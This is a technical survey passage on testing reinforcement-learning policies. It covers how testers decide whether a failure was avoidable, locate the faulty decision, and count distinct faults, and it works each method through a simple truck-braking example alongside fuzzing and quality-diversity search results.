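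The harder state need not be one that the policy is meant to handle, since it only provides evidence about the easier one. But Eniser and colleagues also run the comparison the other way, starting from a state where the policy succeeds and making it easier until the policy fails. They report that this produced about 16,000 additional seed-bugs in Highway and 17,000 in LunarLander. In this direction the altered states are the reported bugs, so the tester has to check that they are allowed inputs. Many of these bugs are also small variations on the same state.

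Enişer also fed bug states back into training to see whether a developer could use them. In Highway, the retrained policies had fewer bugs at the same reward. In LunarLander, retraining helped only when Enişer accepted a 3% lower reward, and in BipedalWalker it didn't help. The bugs that remained may still have been avoidable, because training can fail to find a better policy even when one exists.

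### Deriving the relation from a model of the task

A person has to supply the knowledge that a road with fewer cars is easier. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) instead use a program that derives such relations from a complete description of the task's variables and actions. They measure a policy by the cost of its plan, such as the number of moves to reach the goal, and a plan that never reaches the goal has infinite cost.

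Let c(s) be the cost of the policy's plan from s, and h*(s) the lowest possible cost. The program computes a number D(s, t) that satisfies

D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t)

so D is a guaranteed minimum for how much cheaper the task is from t than from s. If the policy reaches the goal from s, and

c(s) − c(t) < D(s, t)

then t is a bug. For example, suppose t is at least 3 moves closer to the goal than s, and the policy takes 10 moves from s and 9 from t. Some plan from s takes at most 10 moves, so some plan from t takes at most 7. The policy has wasted at least 2 moves, even though it did better from t than from s. The comparisons of Eniser and colleagues would have missed this, because they only notice when the policy does worse on the easier state.

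D can also be negative, so t can be compared with an easier state s. If t is at most 2 moves harder than s, and the policy takes 10 moves from s, then a plan of 12 moves or fewer exists from t. If the policy takes 15 moves from t, or never reaches the goal, it has a bug at t.

To compute D, the program divides the variables into groups, calculates how much a difference in each group can worsen the outcome, and adds up the results. It does this once per task, and comparing two states then takes only a short sum.

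Eisenhut and colleagues use D in two ways. The first method changes one variable of a test state, runs the policy from up to ten such variants and compares the costs. The second stores the lowest known cost for every state the policy has visited. When a lower-cost plan is found for one state, the program uses D to lower the stored costs of related states, and it reports a bug if a state's stored cost drops below the policy's cost from that state. This second method can also use plans from an ordinary search program. The table gives the percentage of test states that each version identified as bugs in five of the nine puzzles.

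| Puzzle | Ten variants | Stored costs | Stored costs with short search | Stored costs with full search tools | All methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 42.7 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 58.1 | 58.4 |
| Transport | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Storage | 10.8 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Floortile | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

The Gripper policy reached the goal from every state in the experiments of *Debugging a Policy*, so the bugs that make its figures look alarming are wasted moves. Someone who cares only about failures should count only the states from which the policy never reaches the goal.

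The relations are most useful for finding bugs quickly. In three of the puzzles where a search tool eventually found clearly more bugs, it took over half an hour to find as many as the relations had. Combining the two gave the best results. It also avoids the main weakness of comparing a policy with itself, because the search can still supply a working plan if the policy fails everywhere.

This method needs far more access to the environment than the one for the three games, which requires only a simulator that the tester can set to a chosen state. It also works only for tasks without randomness. If the program finds no guaranteed relation between two states, it sets D to minus infinity, so the comparison gives no information.

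### Finding another policy that passes

The most direct proof that a failure was avoidable is a policy that avoids it. Developers often have several policies for the same task, because they train more than one and keep the best. Betten and colleagues use such a collection to decide which test cases are worth keeping. They call a test case x solvable if at least one policy passes it, and they score its difficulty with m policies as

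difficulty(x) = I(x) × (number of policies that fail x)/m

where I(x) is 1 if at least one of the m policies passes and 0 if none does. The hardest useful test is one that all but one of the policies fail, with a score of (m − 1)/m.

Take three versions of the truck's policy, which accelerate while the position is below 5, 6 or 7 and brake otherwise.

| Start | Below 5 | Below 6 | Below 7 | Difficulty |
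|---|---|---|---|---|
| at rest at 2 | pass | fail | fail | 2/3 |
| at rest at 0 | pass | pass | fail | 1/3 |
| at rest at 5 | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| position 4, speed 3 | fail | fail | fail | 0 |
| position 9, speed 3 | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

The first row proves that the original policy's failure from position 2 was avoidable. The last three rows all have a score of 0, but for different reasons. The start at position 5 is easy, and failure is unavoidable from the last start. From position 4 at speed 3, a truck that brakes at once stops at 7, but none of the three policies brakes there because they all accelerate at position 4, whatever the speed.

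A solution may exist even if every policy the tester tries fails. The tester should record such a case as undecided unless other evidence shows whether the failure was avoidable, such as the truck's formula, an exhaustive search, or an estimate that predicts failure even under optimistic assumptions.

Betten and colleagues trained more than 100 policies for each of four simplified Atari games and used 15 of the strongest to select test cases. In one experiment, they used an existing tool to generate failures of a single policy and counted how many had a confirmed solution.

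| Game | Failures with a confirmed solution |
|---|---|
| Seaquest | 89% |
| Asterix | 74% |
| Breakout | 63% |
| Space Invaders | 38% |

They suspect that many of the remaining cases have no solution, since the 15 policies are all strong. That is plausible for Space Invaders, where an alien's shot may be one step away when the test begins. But all the policies came from the same learning algorithm and training script, so they may share weaknesses, as the three trucks do. The suspicion would be better supported if the collection included policies from different algorithms, a planner, or a person.

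A passing run can also be weak evidence that a failure was avoidable. In these experiments, a policy fails if its game ends within ten steps, so a policy that is certain to lose at step 11 still passes. Each test case has a fixed seed, so another policy's pass shows only that the failure was avoidable under that seed, which makes it a seed-bug.

The score worked as a way of choosing tests. A separate set of 20 policies failed the selected tests more often than tests chosen from one policy's failures, by about 5% to 23% depending on the game and on how the candidates were generated. Each added policy takes the same amount of computing but raises the difficulty of the tests by less than the one before, so a modest number of policies gives most of the benefit.

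A developer without a collection may already have one on disk. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, compare the final policy with versions of it from earlier in training. An earlier version can be worse overall and still do better from a particular state. They also switch between versions during a run, since a version that never reaches the goal may still handle part of the route better than the others. On planning puzzles, this found bugs about as well as the best existing methods, and combining it with them did better still. (A tester can also search for a safe alternative policy directly, as in the work on finding the decision that caused a failure.)

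### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

The law on automated driving includes a similar test, but compares the system with a person instead of the best possible policy. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a motorway lane. For situations its specific rules don't cover, the 2021 text reproduced by Lexploria requires the system to limit risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

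To apply this, the regulation provides two mathematical models of such a driver, covering three types of event on motorways. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the models separate preventable accidents, which the system has to avoid, from unpreventable ones, which it can only make less severe.

In the earlier of the two models, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If another car cuts in travelling 10 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres in the 1.15 seconds before braking starts. It shrinks by another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and 3.9 metres at full braking, so the driver needs a gap of about 21 metres when the risk first appears.

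Under this model, the collision is unpreventable if the other car cuts in 18 metres ahead. An automated system that reacts in half a second would need only about 14.5 metres to avoid it. The collision is therefore avoidable in the sense of *Debugging a Policy*, because a better policy exists, but the system is not at fault under the more lenient legal test, which compares it with the model driver.

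It is also much easier to apply, because the tester runs one known driver model instead of searching through all possible policies. If the model driver avoids the collision, the collision was avoidable, just as it is when one of Betten and colleagues' policies passes. A crash by the model driver doesn't prove the collision was unavoidable, since a better driver might still have avoided it.

The result depends on how good the model driver is. These models only brake, so a collision that a driver could have prevented by steering into an empty lane counts as unpreventable. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists a July 2021 submission by two industry associations, CLEPA and OICA, titled "Concerns with proposed ALKS performance model".

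The models were also written into the regulation before anyone had checked them against how people drive in real emergencies. Researchers later simulated both models in 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in and the human driver had avoided a collision. One model generally braked later than the people had. If regulators use such a model as the benchmark, they can excuse an automated system for a collision that an ordinary driver prevented.

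## Finding the decision that caused the failure

A bug state can come long before the mistake, so showing that a failure was avoidable doesn't tell a developer which decision to change. When the truck starts from rest at 2, it passes through positions 3 and 5 before it is going too fast to stop, so 2, 3 and 5 are all bug states on this run.

Jain and colleagues look instead for the step at which the agent lost its last guaranteed way out. As before, a state is safe if some policy is certain to avoid failure from it, and unsafe otherwise. A fault is a state s together with the policy's action π(s), where

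s is safe, but T(s′ | s, π(s)) > 0 for some unsafe state s′

The truck's stopping formula shows which states are safe.

| State | Position + speed × (speed − 1)/2 | Safe (at most 10)? | Policy's action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at rest at 2 | 2 | yes | accelerate | bug state |
| position 3, speed 1 | 3 | yes | accelerate | bug state |
| position 5, speed 2 | 6 | yes | accelerate | bug state and faulty decision |
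| position 8, speed 3 | 11 | no | brake | too late |
| position 10, speed 2 | 11 | no | brake | too late |

The policy accelerates three times, but only the third acceleration is a fault. In the last two states, it takes the best available action and still fails.

Cascioli and colleagues point out that every failing run that starts in a safe state contains at least one fault, because the run has to leave the safe states at some point. Without randomness it contains exactly one, since a state that could lead back to safety would itself be safe. With randomness there can be more, for example when a risky action happens to turn out well and the policy later makes another mistake.

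### Working backwards from a failure

Jain and colleagues' program begins by searching for failing runs. It picks a starting point at random and lets the policy choose every action, but the program chooses which random outcomes occur. It gives priority to outcomes that look closest to failure, such as a truck nearer the end of the track. If several look equally close, it can look further ahead until one looks closest. This method found many more failing runs than choosing outcomes uniformly at random. Looking ahead without a limit worked best but took by far the longest.

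The program then goes through a failing run from back to front and asks at each state whether a safe policy exists. For the truck, it goes like this:

1. At position 10 with speed 2, the three actions lead to 13, 12 and 11. The state is unsafe.
2. At position 8 with speed 3, accelerating or holding speed takes the truck past the end. Braking leads to position 10 with speed 2, which the program already knows is unsafe, so this state is unsafe too.
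3. At position 5 with speed 2, accelerating leads to the state in step 2. Holding speed leads to position 7 with speed 2, and the truck can stop from there. The state is safe, so accelerating was a fault.
4. At positions 3 and 2, the policy's own action leads to a state now known to be safe, so both are safe.

Working backwards saves effort because the program stores each answer and uses it for the state before.

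Jain and colleagues use a search called TarjanSafe to decide whether a state is safe. It tries an action and checks every possible outcome in the same way. If any outcome is unsafe, it goes back and tries another action. It can stop when it returns to a state it is already examining, because an agent that can go round a loop forever never has to fail. The simplest such loop is a parked truck, which stays in the same state.

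A loop is safe only if every random outcome along the way is safe too. TarjanSafe therefore records a loop's states as safe only after it has checked the whole loop. It tracks loops with an algorithm by Robert Tarjan.

This delay can greatly increase the running time. Schmalz and Jain construct a task with d layers and only 2d + 2 states in which TarjanSafe has to follow 2ᵈ paths. With 30 layers, the task has 62 states and over a billion paths. Their replacement, iPI, starts with one candidate policy, changes it where it proves unsafe, and repeats until the policy is safe or no safe policy can exist. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the task. The two were about equally fast on Jain and colleagues' tasks, but iPI did far better on a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to keep dodging obstacles.

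### Limiting departures from the policy

A safe alternative is more useful to a developer if it is close to the existing policy. Jain and colleagues call a state r-safe if some safe policy departs from the tested one at most r times on any run from there. If the tested policy fails from an r-safe state, the state is an r-bug. For a finite r, the smallest number of departures needed satisfies

J(s) = min over actions a of [c(s, a) + max over outcomes s′ of J(s′)]

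where c(s, a) is 0 if a is the policy's own action and 1 otherwise. J is 0 at a goal and r + 1 at a failing state, and s is r-safe exactly when J(s) ≤ r.

From position 5 with speed 2, the truck needs to depart from the original policy once. If it holds its speed once, it reaches position 7, and the original policy then brakes and stops at 8. From position 1 with speed 4, the truck needs to depart twice. If it brakes only at position 1, it reaches position 4 with speed 3, where the policy accelerates again and overruns, so it has to brake at position 4 as well.

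Some bugs are not r-bugs for any finite r. For example, if a policy accelerates at every step and the episode never ends, a safe driver has to overrule it without limit. A departure inside a loop counts against the r allowed departures on every pass, which rules out many of the loops that make TarjanSafe fast.

### How often the method finds a fault

Jain and colleagues ran experiments on 13 planning and control tasks, including the truck on a line. For each task, they used the best-performing neural network policy that was still unsafe. TarjanSafe without a limit on departures identified at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and in those runs it almost always found exactly one.

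The search may find no fault in a failing run because the run started in an unsafe state, or because the search ran out of time or memory. The 14% is therefore not an estimate of how many failures were unavoidable.

When the aim was only to confirm bugs, limiting r to 1 or 2 saved no time overall and missed many bugs. But locating a fault also requires proving that the next state is unsafe, which means ruling out every alternative policy. A small r leaves far fewer alternatives, so the limited search was faster on some of the runs where the unlimited search was slow.

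The limited search gives a less conclusive result because a state that is not 1-safe may still be safe with two departures. The search can therefore identify a decision as the fault even though the agent could still have avoided failure afterward. It also reported several faults on the same run much more often.

### Repairing the located decisions

Cascioli and colleagues tested whether locating faults helps make a policy safer. They used policies made of small decision trees whose outputs add up to a score for each action, and they tried two repairs. The first forbade only the faulty decisions. The second adjusted the trees as little as possible to change those decisions, which could also change the policy's action in similar states. The table shows the percentage of starts from which each policy was unsafe.

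| Task | Faults located | Before repair | Only the exact decisions forbidden | Trees adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way truck line, no ice | 11,349 | 100% | 95.3% | 1.2% |
| One-way truck line, icy, with parking | 27 | 99.6% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Aircraft-parts logistics | 203 | 100% | 79.1% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 357 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0% |

The located faults were clearly useful, but as examples of what to change more than as a complete list. In the first row, forbidding 11,349 decisions hardly helped, because the policy made similar mistakes in other states. (These are separate pairs of state and action, which may have far fewer causes.)

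Repairs rarely made the policies worse at reaching their goals. But in one block-stacking task, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 92% to 37% because the repaired policy got stuck in loops.

A successful repair doesn't prove that the tester found the right decision. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) sets the task of repairing a network with a planted fault and scores the diagnosis separately. Some repairs succeeded without undoing the fault. Similarly, holding speed at position 3 instead of position 5 also keeps the truck on the track, although accelerating at 3 was not a fault.

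### The fault depends on the model

Jain and colleagues' method can work without access to the policy's internals, but it needs a model of the environment, and the choice of model can change which decision the method identifies as the fault.

Suppose up to k of the truck's brake commands may fail in a run. In the worst case, each failure carries the truck further by its current speed before it starts to slow down. A state with k failures still possible is therefore safe exactly when

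position + speed × (speed − 1)/2 + k × speed ≤ 10

Now take the same run from rest at 2, in which the brakes happened to work every time.

| Brake failures the model allows | Faulty decision |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | accelerating at position 5 |
| 3 to 7 | accelerating at position 3 |
| 8 or more | accelerating at position 2 |

The record and the policy are the same in every row, so a tester who reports a faulty decision should also report what the model allows to go wrong.

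The failure may also come from an action that the policy chose but the agent didn't carry out, a kind of fault that Natan and colleagues study. If the brakes always work in the model, but the policy chooses to brake at speed 3 and the truck still moves 3 units, the brakes failed at that step. With a complete record and no randomness in the policy or the environment, a single mismatch like this identifies the action that failed. Identifying it is much harder if the brakes fail only now and then, or if the record has gaps.

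### Replacing decisions and rerunning

Without a model, a tester can change one decision, let the policy continue, and see whether the run now passes. This requires only a simulator that can repeat a run. In the truck's run from 2, holding speed once has these effects:

| Decision replaced at | Result |
|---|---|
| position 2 | same run one step later, failure |
| position 3 | stops at 7 |
| position 5 | stops at 8 |
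| position 8 | failure |
| position 10 | failure |

Replacing either of two decisions in the run prevents the failure. The later decision is the fault, so a reasonable rule is to select the last such decision. This rule can fail when preventing the failure requires changing more than one decision. For example, accelerating from position 1 with speed 4 is a fault, but no single replacement from there prevents the overrun.

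*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) measures the effect of a decision as the expected reward with the policy's action minus the average with a randomly chosen action. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the policy's action at position 5 gives 0. Of the three possible actions, holding and braking lead to a pass and accelerating leads to a failure, so the average is 2/3 and the effect is −2/3. The effect at position 3 is also −2/3. The measure correctly shows that both accelerations contributed to the failure, but it doesn't identify which one made the failure unavoidable.

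Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, replace many decisions at once. In each run, their program picks a random set of states and substitutes a default action there, such as repeating the previous action. For every state, it counts the passes and failures with the policy's own action and with the default. Formulas borrowed from software debugging turn the four counts into a score. (Taken literally, the printed formulas give high scores to states where the policy's own action goes with failure, which is the opposite of the stated aim, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the direction.)

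The aim is to find the decisions that matter most for success by ranking the states in which the policy makes them. In Cart-Pole, keeping the policy's own action in the top-ranked 31% of states and using the default elsewhere recovered 90% of the reward. A random ranking needed 65% of states to do the same. In 6 of 23 Atari games, the ranking never recovered 90%, partly because the program had not encountered enough of the states. In 20 small maze tasks with lava to avoid, McNamee and Chockler's rankings performed about as well as those of Pouget and colleagues.

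A decision can be important and still be correct. Pouget and colleagues compared a good Cart-Pole policy with a poor one and found that the two policies chose the same action in 80% of the states ranked in the top 10% by importance. Most of the differences were in lower-ranked states, so a tester who inspected only the top 10% would have missed much of what was wrong with the poor policy.

The default action also matters. At position 5, the truck had just accelerated, so repeating its previous action changes nothing, and the ranking can't reveal the fault. Holding speed would be a better default here, but a tester who doesn't yet know what is wrong may not think of it.

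### Boundary states

A tester can also look for states where a wrong decision would be fatal and see what the policy does there. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) calls a state bad if every policy fails from it with probability 1. A boundary state is one that is not itself bad but has at least one action that can lead to a bad state.

Position 5 with speed 2 is a boundary state for the truck because accelerating there is fatal. Position 6 with speed 3, which the truck reaches from a standing start at 0, is also a boundary state, but the policy brakes there in time. Whether a state is a boundary state depends only on the environment, so the tester has to run the policy to find out whether it makes the mistake.

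The search needs samples from the simulator but no model. It tries actions until it completes the task, and goes back whenever it reaches a failure. The states on the successful route where it had to go back are treated as boundary states. To see random outcomes, it repeats each action

n = log(1 − c)/log(1 − p)

times, where p is the smallest probability of any outcome and c is the desired confidence. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this gives 22 repetitions. That is a 90% chance of seeing one particular outcome of one action, so a long search will probably miss something.

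Tappler and colleagues applied the method to agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. Each test replays a recorded sequence of actions up to a boundary state, or to a few steps before or after it, and then hands control to the agent. The test fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps.

The recorded actions come from the search, so they can take the agent to a state it would never reach by itself. The truck's policy fails from the boundary state at position 4 with speed 3, but it never reaches that state when the truck starts from rest. A tester still has to check whether such a state is an allowed input.

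### When no single decision stands out

Jain and colleagues' definition can identify a decision as the fault even if it was no worse than the ones before it. For example, a car might drift towards the edge of a road while its policy makes fifty tiny steering corrections a second, all slightly too weak. The fault is the last correction after which the car could still have recovered. Changing that correction alone may keep the car only a few millimetres further from the edge, and the next weak correction would undo the gain. A limit of r = 1 is of little use here, and a developer would learn more from the whole drift.

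Chance can also spread an error over several decisions. If each brake command has a 10% chance of failing, the truck that starts at 0 is already in an unsafe state after its first acceleration. Yet few people would blame that step, because a careful driver could still make an overrun very unlikely. Cascioli and colleagues suggest setting an upper bound on the probability of failure and blaming the action that makes it impossible to stay within it. They leave the method for finding such faults to future work.

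The truck is simple enough to do this by hand. At position 3 with speed 2, the best policy overruns about 0.02% of the time. If the truck accelerates to position 6 with speed 3, even the best policy from there overruns 19.8% of the time. With a bound of 5%, the decision to accelerate at position 3 is the fault, which seems much fairer. But if ten decisions each added one percentage point to the risk, only the one that crossed the bound would still count as the fault.

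Several decisions can also cause a failure together. The truck at position 1 with speed 4 has to brake twice, so repairing its first fault exposes another at position 4. Cascioli and colleagues therefore repeat the search after each repair, which took 22 rounds on one logistics task. McNamee and Chockler leave the combined effects of decisions at different times to future work.

An agent that walks back and forth between two rooms forever is an even harder case. It never reaches an unsafe state and could leave at any moment, so the definition finds no fault. Adding a deadline solves that problem, but the definition can then pick out an odd decision as the fault. Suppose the truck must also reach position 8 within 6 steps. Starting from rest at 3, it stops at 7 on step 4 and stays there. It could still arrive in time by setting off on step 6, so the definition counts staying put on step 6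 as the fault, but not the same decision on step 5.

If poor performance is the problem, it may be better to ask how much each decision cost. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that any policy could still collect from s, and rₜ the reward at step t. The loss at that step is

V*(sₜ) − [rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁)]

Without randomness or discounting, the losses add up to the gap between the best possible total and the policy's own, because the V* terms in between cancel out. If the truck earns a point per unit of track and the run ends when it stops, the run from 0 earns 9 points out of a possible 10. The first five decisions lose no points. The policy loses the missing point when it brakes at position 9 with speed 1 instead of rolling on to 10 and then stopping.

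This calculation can show how much each of many small errors contributed to a failure, but it needs V*, which is rarely available. Tappler and colleagues use a weaker standard for performance. They generate varied runs that do well at the task, hand control to the agent at points along them, and compare its average reward from there with the reward from the generated runs. If the agent does worse, it has lost reward somewhere after that point, though the comparison doesn't identify which decision was responsible.

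## Counting distinct faults and covering behaviours

Even after finding the faulty decision in every failing run, we still don't know how many faults a policy has. Suppose the truck may also start while moving, its brakes always work, and a search returns four failing starts. All four failures were avoidable according to the stopping formula.

| Start | Positions | Top speed | First brakes at | Faulty decision |
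|---|---|---|---|---|
| at rest at 2 | 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 11 | 3 | 8 | accelerating at 5 with speed 2 |
| position 3, speed 1 | 3, 5, 8, 10, 11 | 3 | 8 | accelerating at 5 with speed 2 |
| position 0, speed 1 | 0, 2, 5, 9, 12 | 4 | 9 | accelerating at 5 with speed 3 |
| position 1, speed 2 | 1, 4, 8, 11 | 4 | 8 | accelerating at 4 with speed 3 |

The run from position 3 is the run from position 2 without its first step, so both contain the same faulty decision. The four runs therefore contain three distinct faulty decisions. All three have the same cause, which is that the policy starts braking at a fixed position however fast the truck is going.

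### Four counts from the same runs

A report on this truck could truthfully give the number of problems as four, three, two or one, depending on what the tester counts.

There are four failing inputs. This count is the easiest to produce, but it grows with the amount of testing. If the tester tries every whole-number position from 0 to 10 at every speed from 0 to 3, 17 of the 44 starts fail. Four of these would fail under any policy. The other 13 contain seven faulty decisions between them, although the policy has not changed. If the truck could start at any fractional position, the number of failing inputs would have no limit.

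There are two final states if the tester records only the truck's final position, 11 or 12, and three if the tester also records its speed. Any simulator can supply this information. But different mistakes can lead to the same place, as they do from the starts at 2 and 1.

A behaviour space can separate such runs because it describes each whole run by a few measured features. The tester divides the range of each feature into intervals to form a grid of cells, then counts the cells that contain a failure. With top speed and the position of first braking as the features, the four runs fall into three cells, which happen to match the faulty decisions exactly.

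The number of causes matters most to a developer and is the hardest to establish. The best evidence is usually a repair. If the truck never accelerates beyond speed 2 and brakes whenever it is going faster, all four starts pass, which supports a single cause. Lowering the braking threshold from 6 to 5 makes only three of them pass, so a tester who tried that repair first might report two causes.

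Lowering the threshold to 4 makes all four pass, which seems to support the rival diagnosis that the truck merely brakes too late. The tester needs another start to tell the two diagnoses apart. From position 3 at speed 3, the truck with the lower threshold accelerates and overruns, although it could have stopped at 6, while the truck with the speed limit passes. The number of causes can therefore depend on which repairs the tester tries and which inputs are allowed.

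The repair also has to be small. Replacing the whole policy might remove every avoidable failure at once, but that wouldn't show that they all had one cause. Retraining a neural network has a milder version of this problem, because it can change many decisions together. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, retrained a collision-avoidance system for aircraft using the crashes they had found, and a new search of the same length found 29 crashes instead of 139. The retraining helped, but the drop of 110 crashes doesn't show how many faults it fixed.

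### Coverage without failures

Testers also count the cells that contain any run, whether it passed or failed. This count, called behaviour coverage, measures how widely the tests have exercised the policy. For the truck, the eleven standing starts from 0 to 10 fall into eleven different cells, and only one of those runs fails.

High coverage is not evidence of a defect. Repairing the truck with the speed limit reduces its coverage. The same eleven starts then fall into only eight cells, because the truck no longer reaches speed 3.

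Coverage is more useful for judging a test that found no faults. If a thousand runs pass but all fall into the same few cells, the tester has learned little about how the policy behaves elsewhere. A cell may be empty because the tests missed that behaviour, because the policy never acts that way, or because the environment makes it impossible. The percentage of the grid covered is therefore hard to interpret, and the number of cells reached is safer to report.

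### The novelty measure in MDPFuzz

A search can try to increase coverage by favouring runs unlike those it has already seen. The program of Pang and colleagues, MDPFuzz, does this as part of fuzzing, a method that makes small random changes to earlier test inputs. It keeps a pool of starts and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a start from the pool, more often one where a small change has a large effect on the total reward.
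2. Change it slightly and run the policy.
3. If the run ends in a crash, record the new start as a finding.
4. Otherwise, add the new start to the pool if its run earned less reward than the original or went through an unusual sequence of states.

To decide what is unusual, the program estimates the probability density of the sequence:

density = p(s₀) × the product over t of p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)/p(sₜ)

Here p(sₜ) is the density of a single state among earlier runs, and p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the density of a pair of consecutive states. The program estimates both with Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped curves. A low density means the run differs from earlier ones.

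In an example from Pang and colleagues, a run has a density of 0.008, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the program keeps the run's starting state and updates the curves. The update raises the run's density to 0.048, so similar runs no longer count as new. The calculation takes about a quarter of a second regardless of how many runs there have been, whereas comparing a run with 1,000 stored runs one by one took 54 seconds.

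The formula treats a run as a chain of steps, which is sensible for the truck. The run from position 2 at speed 1 is the run from rest at position 1 without its first step, so it adds no new steps to those in the longer run. The run from rest at position 5 shares no steps with either.

Novelty affects only where the program searches next. In step 3, the program records every crashing start, even one almost identical to an earlier finding, so its total is still a count of failing inputs.

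Pang and colleagues reported that the search found more crashes with the novelty rule. In the aircraft task, the version without the rule had almost stopped finding crashes after four hours, while the full version found 37 more in the next eight. They also reported that the full version covered a larger range of state sequences. However, they measured this range with the same kind of density model that had guided the search, which probably favoured the full version.

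#### The replication

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, tested the claim by removing the novelty rule and keeping the rest of the program. They first found serious bugs in the original code. In a task where several agents have to reach landmarks without colliding, the program had filled its pool with the end states of runs instead of their starts. In a walking task, about one change in five left the input as it was. After these corrections, the version without the novelty rule found more failures in three of the four tasks, all except the driving simulator CARLA.

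The researchers then rewrote both versions from scratch, added three tasks and gave each version 5,000 tests per task. The simpler version found at least as many failures in all seven tasks. On average, it found 175% more in the aircraft task and 33% more in CARLA. It was also faster, since computing the novelty more than doubled the running time in every task except CARLA, where the simulation itself is slow.

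The settings don't seem to explain the novelty rule's poor results. The researchers tried 20 combinations of two settings, and none made the rule worthwhile. Changing the threshold also made little difference, because most densities were either close to zero or enormous. This may come from multiplying so many terms. If each of a hundred terms is 0.5, the product is about 10⁻³⁰, and if each is 2, it is about 10³⁰. Thresholds of 0.01 and 1 would then divide the runs in almost the same way.

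This is strong evidence against Pang and colleagues' main claim for the rule, that it helps find more failures. It is weaker evidence about the variety of failures, because the replication mainly counted failing inputs. The researchers also plotted the failures in two dimensions, and in four of the seven tasks both versions' failures were spread much like those from random testing. In CARLA and the landmark task, random testing found a wider range of failures, while both versions of the fuzzer concentrated on particular clusters. The plots compress many dimensions (406 in CARLA) into two, so they are only a rough guide.

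### Quality-diversity search

In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni and colleagues look for varied faults using quality-diversity search, a family of methods for finding many different solutions to a problem instead of a single best one. Robotics researchers use these methods to vary a robot's policy and find, for example, several ways for it to get out of a maze. In testing, the search keeps the policy fixed and varies the starting conditions.

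The search needs a measure of quality and a description of behaviour. The researchers use total reward to measure quality, looking for low values, and a pair of features to describe behaviour. They studied two methods that weight quality and behaviour differently.

#### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites keeps the best start it has found in each cell of the grid. In these experiments, it works like this:

1. Run the policy from 1,000 random starts and place each start in the cell for its behaviour.
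2. Pick a stored start, change it slightly and run the policy again.
3. If the new run falls into an empty cell, store its start there.
4. If the cell already has an occupant, keep whichever of the two earned less reward.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the tests run out.

Suppose the truck again earns one point per unit of track. The run that starts at rest at position 2 earns 9 points and goes into the cell for top speed 3 and first braking at 8. When the search tries a start at position 3 with speed 1, that run earns 8 points, falls into the same cell and replaces the first run. The grid now contains one entry for one faulty decision.

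This can go wrong if the cells are too coarse, for example if top speed is the only feature. From position 4 at speed 2, the truck reaches speed 3 and stops safely at 10, earning 6 points. This passing run would replace the failing one, so the grid would show a pass where there are known failures. A tester should therefore log every run and not rely on the final grid. Mazouni and colleagues count a cell as faulty if at least one failing start fell into it.

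#### Novelty Search

Novelty Search ignores reward. Each round uses a population of 100 starts, and the method favours those whose behaviour is furthest from earlier behaviour. A run's novelty is its average distance to the three nearest runs in the behaviour space. If this exceeds a threshold, the method adds the run to an archive for later comparisons.

Suppose the archive contains the truck's runs from rest at positions 0, 1 and 2. All three have a top speed of 3, and the truck first brakes at 6, 7 and 8 respectively. The run from position 3 at speed 1 has the same top speed and first braking position as the last of these, so its distances from the archived runs are 2, 1 and 0, and its novelty is 1. The run from position 0 at speed 1 has a top speed of 4 and first brakes at 9, so its novelty is about 2.3. Novelty Search would explore around position 0 at speed 1, whether or not that run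 failed.

#### Three tasks and their behaviour spaces

Mazouni and colleagues compared both methods with MDPFuzz and random testing on three tasks.

| Task | What the search varies | What counts as failure | Features of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | the initial force on the spacecraft | crashing or leaving the screen | horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground |
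| Bipedal Walker | a sequence of 15 stretches of ground, each flat or with a pit, steps or a stump | the body touching the ground | position relative to the goal and tilt of the body, averaged over the run |
| Taxi | the positions of the taxi, the passenger and the destination | an illegal action or hitting a wall | number of actions before picking up the passenger, and from then until dropping them off |

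Each method had 5,000 tests per task and a 50 by 50 grid for recording the results. The researchers repeated every search with 10 random seeds and reported medians. The table shows how many failing inputs each method found compared with random testing.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Bipedal Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
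| Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites is the safest choice because it is the only method that beat random testing in every task. Novelty Search sometimes did better than MAP-Elites, but its results varied a lot from seed to seed. It probably depends heavily on its first population of starts.

The two search methods compare less favourably with random testing when faulty cells are counted instead of failing inputs. In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found failures in up to 189% more cells than random testing did, and Novelty Search in up to 138% more, but there was no significant difference in the other two tasks. In Bipedal Walker, one of those two, Novelty Search found 56% more failing inputs but not clearly more distinct faulty behaviours, so reporting only the failing inputs would have overstated what the extra failures revealed.

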